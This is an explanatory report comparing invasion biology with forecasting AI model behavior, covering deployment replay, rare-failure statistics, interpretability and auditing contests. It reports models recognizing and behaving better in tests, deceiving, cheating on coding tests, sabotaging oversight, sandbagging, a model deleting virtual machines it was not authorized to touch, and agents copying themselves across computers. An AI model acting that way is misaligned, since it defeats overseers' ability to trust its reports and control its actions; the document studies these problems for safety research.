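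The team also gave a model multiple-choice questions in which one answer was to seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They varied the instructions that told the model what role to play, and forecast the highest chance of a bad answer under any of them. The average error was five percentage points, but it rose to 14 when no instruction in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The team warned that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it does in an open-ended task.

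In all these experiments, the prompts for the small test and the large deployment came from the same source. The results therefore show that the method can handle up to a thousandfold increase in scale, but they don't show whether it can handle a change in what people ask.

### Replaying real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) dealt with that problem by using real conversations between users and an older model. They removed the older model's last reply from each conversation and had the new model write a new one. Another model graded these replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the share of bad replies was the forecast. After the release, the team checked the forecast by grading real conversations with the new model in the same way.

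The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. Across 60 forecasts for three of those models, the correlation between the predicted and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

That figure makes the method look better than it is, for much the same reason that the 91 percent did in the carp model. Some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others, so a forecaster who knew only which ones were common would also get a high correlation. A harder test is whether the replay is more accurate than assuming the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one.

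For GPT-5.4, it did so for only 11 of the 20 kinds, and its average score was no better. The table shows the rates per 100,000 replies for six of the 20 kinds.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast by replay | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing (disallowed content) | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate (disallowed content) | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
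| Harassment (disallowed content) | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay gave the better forecast in the first three rows, and the old model's rate was better in the last three. Overall, the replay was closer for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehavior whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less. A developer can't use this to choose between the two methods, since nobody knows before release which rates will change that much.

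The replay can predict a change, which a forecast of "same as last time" cannot. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84 percent of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that caused trouble in the past, cover only some kinds of misbehavior. For those kinds, the usual tests got the direction right in seven of 13 cases, about what chance would produce, and the replay got it right in 12.

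The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. It was 21 times as common in GPT-5.4 as predicted from the replay. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed the main suspected cause. They estimate that the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the two had matched perfectly, but they have not yet shown this on a new release.

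The team also revised its GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release. It registered the first set on March 6, 2026, before the release, and the revised set on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the observed rates.

The study left out business customers, OpenAI's coding product and conversations with attached files, so its main results apply to ordinary chat. Replay is harder when a model works as an agent, editing files and running commands, because its next step depends on the state of outside systems. Running an untested model on those systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The National Academies committee saw the same problem with growing potentially invasive plants to see whether they would spread. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the outside systems' responses. When that model had enough background material, a model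 trying to tell the imitations from real sessions did no better than chance.

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can replay public conversations. When the team used WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) argue in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that governments and independent researchers need realistic ways to evaluate models, and that hand-written tests are often unrealistic.

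### How much testing would a rare failure need?

Software engineers faced the problem of rare failures long before chatbots existed. One often-quoted requirement for airliners allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how many hours of failure-free operation it would take to show that a program was that reliable.

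Suppose a program has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, and the observer began with no opinion about its failure rate. The chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is then

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

If *t* equals *t*₀, the chance is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. For an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it would need to have already run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing.

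The same formula works for requests. Suppose a model receives a billion requests a day, and its developer has tested it on a million typical requests without one catastrophic reply. The chance of no catastrophic replies on the first day is 1 million / 1,001 million, or about 0.1 percent. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as three per million, which would mean 3,000 catastrophic replies a day. For an even chance of a day without any, the developer would need to test a billion requests without a catastrophic reply, and for a 99 percent chance, 99 billion.

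These figures assume that the developer knows nothing else about the model. A developer with good reason to think that failures are very rare can be more confident, but mostly because of that reason rather than the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who tests a program for 1,000 hours can conclude that it will probably last a million only if they believed almost as much before the test. Methods for examining a model's internals might someday give developers good reason to expect very few failures.

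Replaying conversations has the same limit. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A replay of one million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of including such a failure. But a service handling a billion conversations a day would produce about 100 of them daily.

The extreme-value method may help, because going from a million requests to a billion is a thousandfold increase, the largest that Jones and colleagues tried. But they never worked with a billion requests, and the method can't predict a failure that occurs only with a kind of prompt missing from the test. Logs of real use reach a billion requests in a day, but by then the failures have already happened, and someone still has to find them.

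### New uses and new models

A clean record is evidence only about conditions like those in which it was collected. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a failure rate measured in one setting into a rate for another.

Changes in use seem to have mattered fairly little for ordinary chat. In the GPT-5.4 study, differences between old and new conversations caused much smaller errors than the replay software did. But the models were released only months apart, and Williams and colleagues caution that the results don't show how well replay would work after a big jump in capability. A more capable model attracts new uses, and people trying to misuse it will adapt their prompts to it.

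Each release is also a new system. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that even a repair can introduce a new fault, so a program has to run for a long time after each repair before its earlier record is useful for predicting its behavior again. A new model is usually a bigger change than a repair.

The developer's own history helps only a little. If a developer's last *n* products all met a standard, and we knew nothing beforehand about its success rate, the chance that the next one will meet it is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). After five successes, that is six in seven. Littlewood and Strigini say even this is probably optimistic, because it treats the new product as similar to the old ones.

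The behavior of OpenAI's models can change a lot between releases. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the rate of disallowed extremist content rose more than fivefold, though only to about five per 100,000 replies. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, although the rates remained low. In one replayed session, a user had authorized the deletion of three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking and shut down the work running on them.

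### When a model recognizes a test

Another weakness of conventional tests is that models can usually tell them from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked it to sort them into tests and real conversations. It labeled about 99 percent or more of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests as tests, but mislabeled only about 5 percent of real conversations as tests. The clues were often obvious, such as questions phrased like an exam.

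A model that can spot a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, or behave differently because of it. But OpenAI researchers report that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend.

The resulting error could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 99 percent of test prompts, it will misbehave in 0.01 percent of tests. If it mistakes 5 percent of real conversations for tests, it will misbehave in 0.95 percent of real conversations, a rate 95 times as high. Running more tests of the same kind would make the developer more confident in the 0.01 percent figure without bringing it closer to the real rate.

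Replayed conversations largely avoid the problem of models recognizing tests, at least for now. GPT-5.2 labeled only about 5 percent of them as tests, the same share as for real conversations. But replays can only reproduce situations that have already come up. To find out how a model would behave in a rare and dangerous situation, testers usually have to invent one, and models are more likely to recognize an invented situation as a test.

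### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the release because its researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model would also go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that it did worse than its predecessor on two tests, which covered staying within the authorized task and reporting its own actions.

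OpenAI's decision relied on bad test results, which are more trustworthy than good ones if models tend to behave better when they recognize a test. OpenAI only had to judge that the model fell short of its standard, which did not require knowing how often the model would deceive people in ordinary use. Comparing it with the previous model on the same tests could help with that judgment.

Tests can also stop a model earlier. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that can block even internal use of a model.

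Because GPT-6.1 Astra never reached the public, nobody can check whether it would have misbehaved as much in ordinary use as it did in the tests. Similarly, Australia can't check whether the plants it turns away would have become invasive there.

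## How well does knowledge of an AI model's internals predict its behavior?

Looking inside a model can sometimes reveal a problem before behavioral tests do, but nobody can yet predict a model's general behavior from its internals. In a 2026 contest on 56 models with planted misbehavior, an auditor did better with tools that only send prompts and read the replies than with tools that examine the model's internals.

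Researchers study a model's internals anyway because more testing can't easily fill the gaps in its behavioral record. A failure may be too rare to turn up in a test, and a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to explain a network's behavior by identifying the computations inside it. In principle, such explanations could predict behavior in situations nobody has tested.

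### Features and circuits

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. We can treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Researchers look for *features*, which are directions in that space that represent something, such as French text or a mention of a dog. A *circuit* is a set of features and the connections through which they affect one another and the model's output.

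Each artificial neuron contributes one number to the list, but in language models a neuron seems rarely to stand for just one feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how this can happen by training tiny networks that learned to store more features than they had dimensions, which researchers call *superposition*. It works when features are rare, because rare features seldom occur together and so seldom interfere.

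One of these networks fitted five features into two dimensions by pointing them at the corners of a pentagon, so neighboring directions are 72 degrees apart. If one feature is present at strength 1, a reading along its neighbor's direction gives cos 72°, or 0.31, even though the neighbor is absent. A network can remove this error by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero. The reading is then 0.69 for the feature that is present and zero for the other four.

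If two features are present, one on each side of an absent third, the absent feature reads 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. The two present features point in nearly opposite directions, so each reads only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. After the subtraction, the network detects the absent feature and misses the two that are present.

Large models have thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for many more directions that barely interfere with one another. But researchers don't know in advance what a large model's features are, or how many it has. To find them, researchers usually train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They then work out what each direction stands for by reading the text that activates it most.

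### The plan to list every feature

Elhage and colleagues wanted to be confident that a model would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. They proposed identifying every feature in the model so that researchers could check a claim against the whole list, an approach known as *enumerative safety*. Unlike a series of passed tests, a complete list might support claims about any prompt.

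We should expect to find features for deception even in a harmless model, because a model needs to represent deception to follow the plot of a spy novel. Checking that the list of features contains none for deception therefore would not work. Elhage and colleagues suggested proving something narrower, such as that the deception features play no part in particular circuits. That requires understanding the circuits as well as the features.

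In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) called the plan a "north star" for his team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and said there was a significant chance it would not work. He pointed out that machine learning normally deals with average performance, while a claim that a model will never lie is about its worst case.

Since then, researchers have found features in much larger models. According to Anthropic's list of its interpretability papers, its team reported features in a one-layer network in October 2023 and in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in May 2024. In March 2025 the team published a way to trace the steps a model takes in answering a single prompt.

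Researchers have made much less progress toward a complete list of features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, says that no general theorem shows that the recovered features are complete or unique. It adds that failing to find a feature doesn't prove the model lacks it, since the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or too small a dictionary. This is a serious problem for enumerative safety, which depends on showing that something is absent.

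Even the features on the list may not be the ones the model uses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that a sparse autoencoder can split one feature into several, and that a direction can match a description in words without affecting what the network does. It also cites *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), which tested autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points. These scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, so a good score is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's real features.

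Some researchers are trying to identify which features affect a model's behavior. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes early work in which a feature's connections to later parts of the network predicted whether changing the feature would change the model's behavior. Anthropic asks readers to treat such results like preliminary experiments a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead, according to the podcast host Robert Wiblin. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains that his team turned from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to practical tasks on which it could measure success.

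### A warning before the bad behavior

A partial list of a model's features can still help predict its behavior. The best evidence comes from *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model to do one narrow thing badly makes it misbehave in many other ways. Researchers discovered it when they gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extra training on insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

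Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice from a single field, such as car maintenance. When they asked the model trained on car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

To find out what retraining had changed in the model, the team ran the original and retrained models on 44 test prompts and used a sparse autoencoder to compare 2.1 million features. They picked out 1,000 features that had become more active, then *steered* the original model with each one by adding the feature's direction to the activations while the model ran. They kept the ten features that most strongly caused misbehavior when added, and checked that subtracting them from the retrained models made those models misbehave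 less.

The most powerful of the ten features was active mainly on text in which morally questionable characters speak, so the team named it "toxic persona". The increase in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others.

Perfect separation is weaker evidence when there are 2.1 million features to choose from. If we compared nine misaligned models with nine normal ones, a feature that varied at random would have a 1 in 48,620 chance of being higher in every misaligned model than in any normal one, so about 43 of the 2.1 million would separate the two groups by luck. The steering results are stronger evidence, because a feature that separated the models by luck would be unlikely to make GPT-4o malicious when the team added it.

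The team also trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples. With 5 percent bad examples, the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active, but the models showed no misalignment on the behavioral test. They did show it with 25 percent bad health advice and with 75 percent insecure code.

So the feature gave an early warning that more of the bad training data would produce a misaligned model. It is less clear whether the warning was also correct about the model trained on 5 percent bad data. That model may misbehave too rarely for 44 prompts to show it, or it may be harmless, in which case the warning was a false alarm.

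The team got a more encouraging result from a model trained to cheat on coding problems. The model scored zero on the main misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature was more active than before. The increase pointed to a real problem that the test had missed, although it took other behavioral tests to show that the model had become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

The features were less useful for predicting what kind of misbehavior to expect. Adding the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it get more facts wrong. No single feature reproduced any retrained model's pattern of misbehavior.

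Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their case was easy. They already knew what misbehavior to look for, the misbehavior was common, and the extra training was short and narrow. When they repeated the search using only the training examples, without the test prompts, the toxic persona feature and three features for sarcasm were still among the 100 that rose most. But someone who didn't know what was wrong would have had to work out which of the 100 mattered.

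Predicting a model's behavior from changes in its internal features could be hard. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes experiments on several models in which most of the features with the largest changes had no apparent connection to alignment. Many reflected the structure of the prompt or the conversation. Among the rest, features for manipulation, sarcasm and role-play became more active, while those for refusal and empathetic language became less active.

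Features chosen after a model has gone wrong may also be symptoms of the change rather than causes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by identifying the persona directions before the harmful training. It then intervenes on those directions and compares the effect with that of intervening on random ones. This is better evidence of a cause, but it doesn't give a forecast by itself, because a model can contain a harmful persona that its training never brings out.

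### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

A *linear probe* is a much simpler way to use internals. The researcher collects labeled examples, such as harmful and harmless prompts, and finds the weighted sum of the activations that best separates them. Discriminant analysis does the same with measurements of pines.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could detect harmful intent in a user's prompt better than linear probes. They trained both on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, some with new *jailbreaks*, wordings that trick a model into helping with something it should refuse. The team expected the autoencoder to do better on the new prompts because a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples.

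The opposite happened. On the new prompts, the probe scored a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 99.9 percent of the time. The best single autoencoder feature could not separate the training examples well. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Retraining the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap.

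The autoencoder did help the team discover that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The team fixed this before the comparison, so the probe's success was partly due to the autoencoder. Smith and colleagues concluded that autoencoders were still worth keeping for finding problems like this, but they gave research on improving them a lower priority.

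This result counts against only one way of looking inside a model, since a probe reads the same activations. The result also concerned what the user wanted, not what the model would do, because the team labeled a prompt harmful whether or not the model complied.

Probes need labeled examples of what they are supposed to detect, and they can learn the wrong thing. Olah gives the example of an image model in which one layer detects snouts, fur and eyes, and a later layer combines them into a dog's head. A probe on the earlier layer will seem to find a dog detector, although the model hasn't formed one at that point. A deception probe could similarly learn clues that usually accompany deception, and then miss deception that occurs without them.

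### Auditing contests

In an auditing contest, one team trains a model to have a hidden goal or habit, and other teams try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model whose hidden objective was to exploit errors in how its training scored it. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). But human teams can't repeat a contest once they know the answer, and the contest covers only one model.

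Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and built 56 models for it to examine. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user, favoring Russia's interests or inventing citations. The team then trained the models not to admit to these behaviors.

The auditor, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model. In each set of trials it got one extra tool and could make ten guesses at the end. The table gives its success rate with some of the tools, averaged over all the models.

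| Extra tool | What the tool does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion, with generated prompts | Has the model continue raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with generated prompts | Has the model write the user's side of the conversation | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | Forces the model to begin its reply with chosen words | 51.6% |
| None | Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
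| Honesty steering | Changes the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Of these methods, only honesty steering uses the model's internals, and it did worst. Sparse autoencoders, another tool that uses internals, also gave little benefit on average. The best tools of this kind were another form of steering and a model trained to describe activations in words. Each beat ordinary chat on eight of the 14 behaviors.

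How well the internal tools worked depended heavily on how the team had trained the models. The tools helped most with models that had learned their behavior from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the rate by three or four percentage points.

One of the hidden behaviors was skepticism about AI regulation. In one model, the auditor found it in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed active features for AI governance and criticism of government. The internal tool clearly helped, but the auditor found the behavior in 15 of 16 attempts using prefilling with generated prompts.

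In another model, which cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected answers, the autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming. The auditor still asked generic questions and missed the cheating. The features indicated what the model was representing, but the auditor had to infer from them what the model would do.

The three winning tools had an advantage because a second AI model wrote a wide range of prompts for them. Without that help, they scored about 35 percent, no better than chat. Better software for using the internal tools, or a more capable auditor, might improve their results too. But the contest may also have made the internal tools look better than they would in practice, because short, narrow training may leave clearer traces inside a model than a problem that develops over a long training process.

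The contest also measured only sensitivity. All 56 models had hidden misbehavior, so we can't tell how often the auditor would have flagged a harmless one. False alarms may be a problem, because honesty steering often made models report misbehavior they didn't have. As with screening plants for weeds at a border, an audit with many false alarms would be of little use if most models were harmless.

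Behavioral auditing also has a weakness, because prompting may work much worse on a model that doesn't reveal its bias. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent looked for planted biases in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When the agent had no internal tools, its success had a correlation of 0.79 with how often a model stated its bias in that reasoning. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 contest in which behavioral access was not enough to identify models that were deliberately doing badly on tests.

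### Can looking inside a model catch deception?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a 2025 essay that AI developers urgently need to understand their models' internals. He wrote that developers can currently discover jailbreaks only by trial. If they understood the internals, they might block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge a model has. He also argued that opacity keeps AI out of work where a few mistakes could do great harm, because nobody can fully set limits on what a model will do.

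Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, does not expect current research, on internals or anything else, to produce highly reliable ways of checking whether superintelligent systems are safe. He still wants developers to use interpretability as one of several layers of defense, alongside behavioral methods such as setting traps that tempt a model to reveal its intentions.

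Both men favor the research and differ mainly over how much it can achieve. Blocking every jailbreak would require a nearly complete list of features, and the evidence since 2022 gives little reason to expect one soon. Nanda's more modest plan needs only tools that catch some of what the other tools miss.

An internal check adds more to a behavioral audit when the two miss different dangerous models. Suppose the audit misses 40 percent of dangerous models and the internal check misses 50 percent. If the failures are independent, only 20 percent of dangerous models will pass both. If every dangerous model that passes the audit also passes the internal check, 40 percent will pass both, and the internal check will add only false alarms.

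The AuditBench results suggest that prompting and internal tools do not fail independently. Stronger training against confession made models harder to audit by prompting, and the internal tools did badly on the same models. But these results come from one agent that often used the tools poorly, so they don't show that a model able to hide its intentions from a questioner can also hide them from a probe.

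Researchers can also use internals to improve behavioral tests. Nanda cites work at Anthropic on a Claude model that could tell when it was being tested, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods. If steering can make a model treat a test as real use, testers can watch what it does. They would still have to confirm that the unsteered model behaves the same way in real use, since steering can change other behavior, as the false confessions showed.

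## Where does the comparison between species and AI models hold, and where does it break?

The comparison holds best for records of past behavior, because an invasion record describes what a whole organism did in a real place, much as a conversation log describes what a whole model did with real users. It holds less well for traits, because a model's internal features are very different from a plant's traits. It is weakest for invasion itself, because a mussel settles in a new place without anyone choosing it, whereas a developer normally decides where a model runs.

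### Who has compared AI to invasive species?

Most writers who have applied invasion biology to AI did so to warn about systems that spread out of control. Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) likens dangerous AI agents to an invasive species, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that AIs might outcompete humans as an invasive species would. *Python Hunting* (2025), by the lawyers Stone and Stone, compares abandoned robots to the Burmese pythons of the Florida Everglades, which probably descend from released pets. It considers licenses, testing and bounties as remedies. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (2026), by Geist, Meyer and colleagues, derives three indicators of AI risk from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems.

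The nearest thing to a comparison of predictors is a remark in a dispute about *evolvable AI* (AI systems that could evolve as organisms do). Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry distinguish AI that people breed, by choosing which versions to copy, from AI that reproduces without human control. The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that the danger depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answer in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that even breeding can go wrong, because evaluation of complex AI will "inevitably be 'phenotypic'". That is, people will judge the systems by what they do, and so may miss rare catastrophic failures. The short letter doesn't test that prediction against research on models' internals.

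*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes checking whether an AI system has acquired what it needs to evolve, much as one would screen a plant for weedy traits.

None of these works compares how well a model's record predicts its behavior with how well its internals do. Extending the ecologists' result to AI is therefore an argument by analogy, not a finding. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* surveys 55 analogies for AI and describes cases in which the choice of analogy influenced policy.

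### Matching the parts

| In invasion biology | For an AI model | How close is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion history | Behavioral record | Close, for the same version of the model |
| A related weed | An earlier model from the same developer | Fairly close, but developers change models on purpose |
| Climate match | Likeness of tests to real use | Close in purpose, but with no agreed measure |
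| Propagule pressure | Scale of use | Loose for separate conversations, closer for agents that work together |
| Traits | Internal features | Loose |
| Establishment | Being in use | Loose, because people usually decide |

Researchers who weigh the same seeds get the same answer, but researchers looking for features in the same AI model can get different lists if they choose different dictionary sizes. A feature is also part of the mechanism that produces behavior, while seed mass is a result of a plant's biology. Seed mass is more like a model's size or its score on a coding test, and reading a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) is more like predicting invasions from a plant's genes. The weak results of trait models are therefore poor evidence about how well an AI model's internals might someday predict its behavior.

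An earlier model shares a lot with its successor, as related plants do. But a developer trains the new model partly to remove faults found in the old one. The old model's record may therefore overstate those faults in the new model, and it can't reveal faults that only the new model has.

The cane toad shows why tests have to resemble real use. Oliver Sourbut, who writes about AI, describes it as an animal that passed a behavioral evaluation and then failed out of context. Australian sugarcane farmers wanted something to eat the beetles ruining their crop, and the toads would eat the beetles if they could reach them. But in the fields, the beetles lived at the top of the cane, and the toads are poor jumpers and climbers. The toads still spread across Queensland, poisoning native predators.

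A trial in standing cane would have exposed the first problem, but detecting the harm to other species would have required a different test. Researchers who want to release an insect to control a weed now list other plants that might be at risk and check whether the insect will eat them or lay eggs on them, according to Undark (2025).

AI developers have no equivalent of the 16-variable climate-matching formula for measuring how much a test differs from real use. They can check how often a model mistakes a test for a real conversation, but this detects only differences the model can recognize.

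### When more agents behave differently

If every conversation carries the same small risk of failure, a hundred times as many conversations will lead to a hundred times as many failures. Propagule pressure works differently because individuals released together can help one another survive. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) work out what would happen if AI agents also helped one another survive.

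In their model, *N* agents jointly try to break into computers and start more agents there. Each attempt succeeds with probability *p*(*N*) and adds an average of *κN* agents if it does. Meanwhile a fraction *μ* of the existing agents stop running, for example because someone detects them. The population grows if

*p*(*N*) > *μ* / *κ*

Doubling the number of agents multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−*β*), where *β* measures how much collaboration helps. If testers measure a success rate of *p*₀ with *N*₀ agents, the population will grow only above a critical size:

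*N*(critical) = *N*₀ × [(1 − *p*₀) / (1 − *μ*/*κ*)]^(1/*β*)

Suppose 16 agents succeed 10 percent of the time, the population needs a 20 percent success rate to grow, and *β* is 0.035. The critical size is then about 463. In a test, a population of 16 agents would shrink, but 500 of the same agents would multiply. Ecologists call this threshold a strong Allee effect. If the agents worked independently, there would be no critical size, and growth would depend only on each agent's success rate.

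Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and don't claim that current systems are near a threshold. Halving *β* to 0.0175 raises the critical size from 463 to about 13,400, so a developer would have to measure *β* precisely. Still, developers already run far more agents together than they have tested for this danger. OpenAI used about 10,000 at once on a mathematical problem, while its published multi-agent data on cybersecurity tasks cover at most 16.

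### Predicting harm instead of establishment

The ecological evidence that a species' record predicts new invasions is strongest for establishment. For most AI models, establishment is a business decision. A developer puts a chatbot on its servers, and customers choose whether to use it. But people want to predict whether the chatbot will lie or help someone commit a crime, which is more like a species' impact. The evidence that records predict impact is weaker, so the analogy gives less support for using behavioral records to predict AI behavior than the results on establishment might suggest.

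In *Darwin in the machine*, Nugen (2025) examines how evolutionary comparisons encourage people to imagine AI systems as autonomous individuals. That is a good reason to be cautious about applying the species comparison to ordinary chatbots. Agents that copy themselves would fit it better, and Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they also warn that imperfect control over reproduction would favor the systems best at escaping it, as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria.

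### Experiments on models and on plants

A model's internals are easier to experiment on than a species' traits. A researcher with access to a model's weights can change a feature, run the same prompts again and then restore the original. A botanist can't give a pine species heavier seeds and rerun the last century to see whether it still spreads. Experiments on models are also cheap, and anyone with the same model can repeat them. Researchers can read every weight too, although that doesn't mean they understand them.

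Unlike a plant, a model may also change its behavior because someone is assessing it. A clean record in tests is therefore less trustworthy for a model, and researchers have more reason to examine its internals.

Other differences strengthen the case for using records to predict AI behavior. A developer can run a model millions of times before release and log every result, whereas ecologists seldom know how many introductions failed. A trial introduction may also be irreversible. Sourbut lists introduced species he encountered in Australia and says nobody has brought any of them back under control. A developer can usually withdraw a model, unless people have downloaded its weights or it has copied itself elsewhere.

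So AI researchers have better access than ecologists to both kinds of evidence, past behavior and internal traits, and the ecological results don't show which kind benefits more. For now, behavior has the advantage. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still lists as a research goal scalable internal methods that beat "black-box baselines", which use only inputs and outputs.

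Starting with behavior is also cheaper. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, notes that a finite set of behavioral tests can't establish which mechanism produced a behavior. But it describes such tests as essential for deciding what to investigate further, and for basic screening when internal analysis would cost too much. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service screens species in a similar order, examining their biology last.

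### Models without a record

A new model is like a species that nobody has moved outside its native range. It has relatives, but no record of its own in real use. The most capable models are usually new, so the models whose failures could do the most harm often have the thinnest records. Similarly, Hulme writes in *Advancing One Biosecurity to Address the Pandemic Risks of Biological Invasions* that emerging invasive species are increasing worldwide, but that we know little about which of them pose a pandemic threat.

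A model's internals may be an unreliable guide to its behavior when it has no track record, because researchers have tested their tools for studying internals mostly on misbehavior that they had planted or already knew about. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, findings about the internal causes of refusals apply to particular model families and do not certify a model's overall safety. Researchers may have to find the relevant features again in each new model. Trait models have a similar problem when they are applied to newly introduced species.

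A developer could gain confidence in an internal method by using it on successive models and checking its predictions after each release. But this confidence would come from the method's past record, and the method could still fail on a much more capable model.

### When does an old record count for a changed system?

Safety engineers often have to decide whether a component's past use justifies using it again. In *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, Loebl (2013) describes reviewing such a claim for US nuclear regulators. A company and its partner argued that their software was suitable for new reactors because it had run for four or five decades without a failure.

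IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sets conditions for arguments like this. Engineers may use equipment that nobody has assessed under the standard only if it is "proven in use", according to the 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023). Cristal Standards (2026) lists four main conditions:

- The equipment has a stable, documented operating history.
- Its past environment matches the new one.
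- Nobody changed the design significantly during that history.
- Someone recorded, classified and investigated the failures.

Even then, engineers must also meet the standard's requirements for avoiding design faults. Omron's *Can an E/E/PE safety-related system contain hardware and/or software* adds that they must consider how complex and novel the design is and how serious a failure would be, and that they may rely on the record only for the functions it covers. For software, Risknowlogy's *Use of Trusted and Verified Software Elements* recommends recording and freezing the exact version.

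Under these conditions, we could not use a language model's record to predict how its successor will behave, because the design has changed. Even an unchanged model might not meet them if its developer gave it new tools or customers used it for something new.

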